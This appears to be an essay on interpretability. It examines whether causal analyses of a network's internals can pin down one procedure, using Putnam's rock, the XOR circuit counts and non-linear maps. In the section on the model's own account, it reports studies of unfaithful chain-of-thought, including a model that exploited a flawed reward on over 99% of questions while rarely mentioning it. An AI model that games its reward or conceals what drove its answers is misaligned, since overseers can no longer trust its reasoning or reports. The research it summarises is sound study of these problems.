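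We may still need three inferences to get from a model's answers to the conclusion that it understands. The first is from the answers to the procedure that produced them, and it can fail because different procedures can give the same answers. Examining the model's internal states should help, but it requires a second inference, from those states to the procedure. The third is from the procedure to understanding, since even when we know how a system works, we have to decide whether a system that works this way understands anything.

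### Two descriptions of the same bits

Another way to tell whether a row of four digits has an even number of 1s is to check whether the first two digits match, check whether the last two match, and then see whether the two checks agree. For 1001, neither pair matches, so the checks agree and the answer is "yes". For 1011, only the last pair matches, so the answer is "no".

Suppose an engineer opens an unfamiliar system and finds two bits, P and Q. P is 1 when the first two digits in a row of four match. Q is 1 when the whole row has an even number of 1s, and the system answers by reading Q. She concludes that the system works out the answer from all four digits at once and that P does nothing.

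A colleague suggests looking at R, which is 1 when P and Q are equal:

| Row | P | Q | R | Do the last two digits match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 1011 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1110 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

In all sixteen rows, R shows whether the last two digits match, and the answer is "yes" exactly when P and R are equal. The second engineer therefore says that the system compares the pairs, and his experiments support him. When he flips Q, R changes but P does not, and the answer changes. When he flips both P and Q, P changes but R does not, and the answer changes again, as his account predicts. The first engineer objects that flipping P alone has no effect. The second replies that this also flips R, so the two changes cancel out.

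The engineers agree about every bit and every experiment, but not about what counts as changing one thing at a time. The example adapts one from Geiger and colleagues, who point out that we can describe one system with different sets of variables, depending on which changes we treat as basic. If P and Q are on separate chips, we have a reason to prefer the first description. A language model often spreads one piece of information over many neurons, so its hardware gives us much less reason to prefer one description over another.

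### Counting the explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit one very small network. They trained it on "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A system could compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and output 1 if either check succeeds. These algorithms always give the same answer but compute different intermediate results.

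The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search exhaustively. The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still answer perfectly when the rest is removed. They found 85, and there were on average about 536 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that, when altered, behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

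As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off at about four tasks.

Some of this variety in explanations is harmless. A circuit that can perform a task alone may not be the one the intact network relies on. Experiments on the intact network can help identify which circuit it uses, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a case in which altering single components restores a unique explanation. Explanations can also differ only in how much detail they give. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even a complete circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one.

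But Méloux and colleagues kept the level of detail fixed and did not count explanations as different if only their labels differed. As a result, many of the explanations they found do conflict. They admit that tiny networks may be a poor guide to language models, though they found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. They say that anyone who thinks the problem goes away in large models should show why.

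### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam raised a version of this problem in 1988, when he argued that an ordinary rock carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. Chalmers (1996) explains the argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

When the bit-flipping system reads 1011, its bit starts at "even" and then goes to "odd", "odd", "even" and "odd". Over five minutes, a rock never repeats its exact physical state, because its surroundings keep affecting it. We can therefore call its states in minutes one and four "even", and its states in minutes two, three and five "odd". Under this mapping, the rock goes through the same sequence as the bit.

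Chalmers answers that a system carries out a computation only if it would also have gone through the right states in other circumstances. If the row had been 1001, the bit would have ended at "even", while the rock would have done what it did before. On a slightly warmer day, the rock might also have entered states that our mapping doesn't cover.

Chalmers then shows that this reply isn't enough. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which reliably goes through its states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the sequence dependable, and the dial's other settings can stand for the runs that didn't happen. A rock with both meets the stricter condition for every computation of this kind that takes no input. So Chalmers also requires, as Geiger and colleagues explain, that the system divide into parts whose effects on one another match those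 in the computation.

Mark Bishop disputes this reply in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), but he defends only the weaker claim that, over a limited time, every system of the relevant kind goes through the states of one particular run of a program. Even if he is right, we can't identify a procedure from a single run, because we also want to know what the system would do with a different row.

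Putnam extended his argument to objects that take inputs and give outputs. *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* explains that, on his view, an object with the right inputs and outputs carries out every algorithm that could connect them. If so, Block's conversation machine would carry out the same algorithms as a person who gave the same replies, and we could learn nothing about its intelligence by looking inside it.

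### When the map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a similar result for neural networks. They examine a common method in which researchers propose an algorithm and look for a map between its steps and the network's internal numbers. The researchers test the map by replacing the value of one step with the value it would have for another input, then checking whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

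If the map can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task will pass this test on any network that does the task. The proof assumes that:

- we could in principle list all the possible inputs;
- every layer of the network keeps different inputs distinguishable;
- at every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
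- the network gives the right answers.

Because different inputs still produce different states at each layer, a complicated map can in effect identify the input, compute the algorithm's next step itself and select an internal state that produces the required output. The map then contains the algorithm, just as our grouping of the rock's minutes contained the sequence of "even" and "odd".

This also happens in practice. The researchers used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". With a flexible enough map, they perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to language models that still had random weights and couldn't do the task at all.

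### How to narrow the choice

One remedy is to allow only simple maps. When Sutter and colleagues restricted themselves to linear maps, they came close to a perfect match only with a fully trained model. But this restriction assumes that models store information in a simple form, which may not always be true. The researchers found no principled way to balance the risk of missing a real procedure, if the maps are too strict, against the risk of finding one that isn't there, if they are too loose.

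A linear map can also make a model appear to follow a procedure it doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which one neuron is added to a language model. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, but its output connects to nothing. Elsewhere, the model has a state that controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A linear map can combine the two, so that replacing "man" with "woman" in the combined state turns "is" into "are". The model would then seem to make verbs agree with gender. The researchers found such a map in a real model without adding a neuron. Similarly, in the example of the two engineers, P appeared to matter because each experiment on it also changed Q.

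Their other example is harder to spot. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 from the ones column. The researchers looked for this carried 1 in Llama 3.1 8B and found a state that seemed to hold it. Replacing that state with the corresponding one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should make the model answer 81 instead of 91, and interventions of this kind worked well. But when the researchers removed the part of the internal state they had identified, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Addition apparently didn't depend on that part, although models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

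These findings weaken the evidence we get from altering a model's states. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly warns that an effect may come from the intervention itself. The risk seems greatest when researchers train a map to make their interventions succeed. The Othello probes learned only to read the board, and the network still responded correctly to boards that no game could produce. The method that found Claude's Texas features also wasn't designed to make Claude answer "Sacramento". These results are therefore less exposed to the problem, though Sutter and colleagues suspect that it can also affect probes and feature-finding methods.

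Another remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this will help much, because it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation for having one more component than its rival. In their experiments, preferring simplicity still left more than one explanation. The simplest explanation could also be wrong. For Othello-GPT, it would be that the model uses one general rule for trapping discs, but the best evidence suggests that it uses many local rules.

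The most useful remedy is probably to fix the explanation and the map in advance, then predict the results of experiments on new material. The flexible maps that worked well on sentences about Juana and Kristi did badly when the test sentences contained only names absent from the maps' training data. A map that performs part of the computation itself will often fail such a test. *Position* (2026) adds that researchers should state their methods' assumptions, for example that altering one part of a model doesn't activate a normally dormant part.

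No finite number of experiments gives certainty in any science. Méloux and colleagues observe that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. They suggest that an explanation may not have to be unique if it lets us predict and control a model. To decide whether a model understands something, we only need the explanations that fit the experiments to agree on what matters to that question. If, in all of them, Claude's answer about Dallas depends on a state that represents Texas, we don't need to know which is right about the rest.

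### The model's own account

Identifying a model's internal process would be easier if we could rely on its own account of how it reached an answer. Claude incorrectly described how it added 36 and 59. We can't tell from one case how common such mistakes are, but researchers can measure this by introducing something that changes a model's answers and checking whether its written reasoning mentions it.

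In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and three colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 mention the cues that influence their answers. In one version, the models saw multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. The models often followed these cues, and their accuracy on 13 sets of reasoning problems fell by as much as 36 percentage points. They also wrote plausible reasons for the wrong answers, and only one of the 426 such explanations that the researchers read mentioned the cue.

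In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic tested two early reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Claude's explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

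The Anthropic group also trained a model on tasks where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six versions of the experiment its reasoning mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

These rates come from models of early 2025, so we can't infer from them how often current models leave out the real cause. The models in these experiments also didn't need to write down their use of a suggested answer, because a model can adopt one in a single step. In a long calculation, a model may need the written steps to reach the answer, since each new token depends on the text so far. We can test this by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of how a model did a long calculation than of why it preferred one option to another.

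People also misreport the causes of their choices. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone said no. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then sometimes handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most people didn't notice the switch, and some explained their choice by details that only the rejected face had.

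We can't compare these results directly with the models' rates because the tasks are so different. But the shoppers understood what the researchers were asking, so a false account of how someone reached an answer is weak evidence that they didn't understand the question. The same should hold for a model.

### From a procedure to a verdict

Even if everyone agreed on what procedure a model follows, we would need a theory of understanding to say whether the model understands. Grzankowski, who argues that we should judge a model's intelligence by looking inside it, offers part of such a theory. He doesn't claim to know everything intelligence requires, but he thinks a system must at least process symbols partly *because of* what they mean. By contrast, when a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the meaning of the word she is singing has no effect on the glass breaking.

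He takes his account of meaning from the philosopher Fred Dretske. On this view, a state represents something if the system has come to use it as a sign of that thing. The toad, for example, uses certain visual states as signs of flies, which helps it catch them. A thermostat also uses a bending metal strip as a sign of cold, but only because an engineer chose the strip for that job. A trained network is more like the toad, since nobody decided in advance what its internal states would respond to.

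Grzankowski applies this to GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Suppose a sentence mentions that John and Mary went shopping, then names John again as giving away some milk, and stops before naming who receives it. The model adds "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this answer to a circuit that finds the names, suppresses any name that appears more than once and outputs the remaining one. Grzankowski calls this a dumb process. He suggests that a competent speaker would use the fact that John is the giver and that people don't usually give things to themselves.

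This difference could show up in other sentences. Suppose the text is "After John and Mary went to the shops, John asked Mary for some milk, so Mary gave it to". Both names now occur more than once, so the circuit's rule gives no answer, but a competent speaker would say "John". The model might still get it right using something outside the circuit. As *Position* points out, Wang and colleagues didn't say that their circuit included every path that affects the answer. We can therefore be more confident that the circuit is dumb than that the whole model is.

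Whether a circuit counts as understanding can depend on which theory of understanding we use. Leyton-Brown and Shoham define understanding by a high average score and almost no ridiculous answers. If GPT-2 Small met that standard on a narrow class of sentences, such as those in which one person gives something to another and only the giver's name appears twice, by their definition it would understand how to complete them. Learning that it only tracks repeated names wouldn't change this, unless we also widened the class of sentences.

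Grzankowski is more hopeful about Othello-GPT. He says that if the network developed its internal board in training and uses it because of what it represents, then it shows a real spark of intelligence, though perhaps not enough to count as an intelligent player. He leaves open exactly what its states represent, since it has never had contact with a physical board. Harnad would say that the names of the squares mean nothing to the network, because none of its symbols connects to anything it has seen or done. Even if the two philosophers accepted every experiment on Othello-GPT and agreed on every step of its procedure, they would still disagree about whether a system needs the senses to understand, and more measurements of the network wouldn't settle that.
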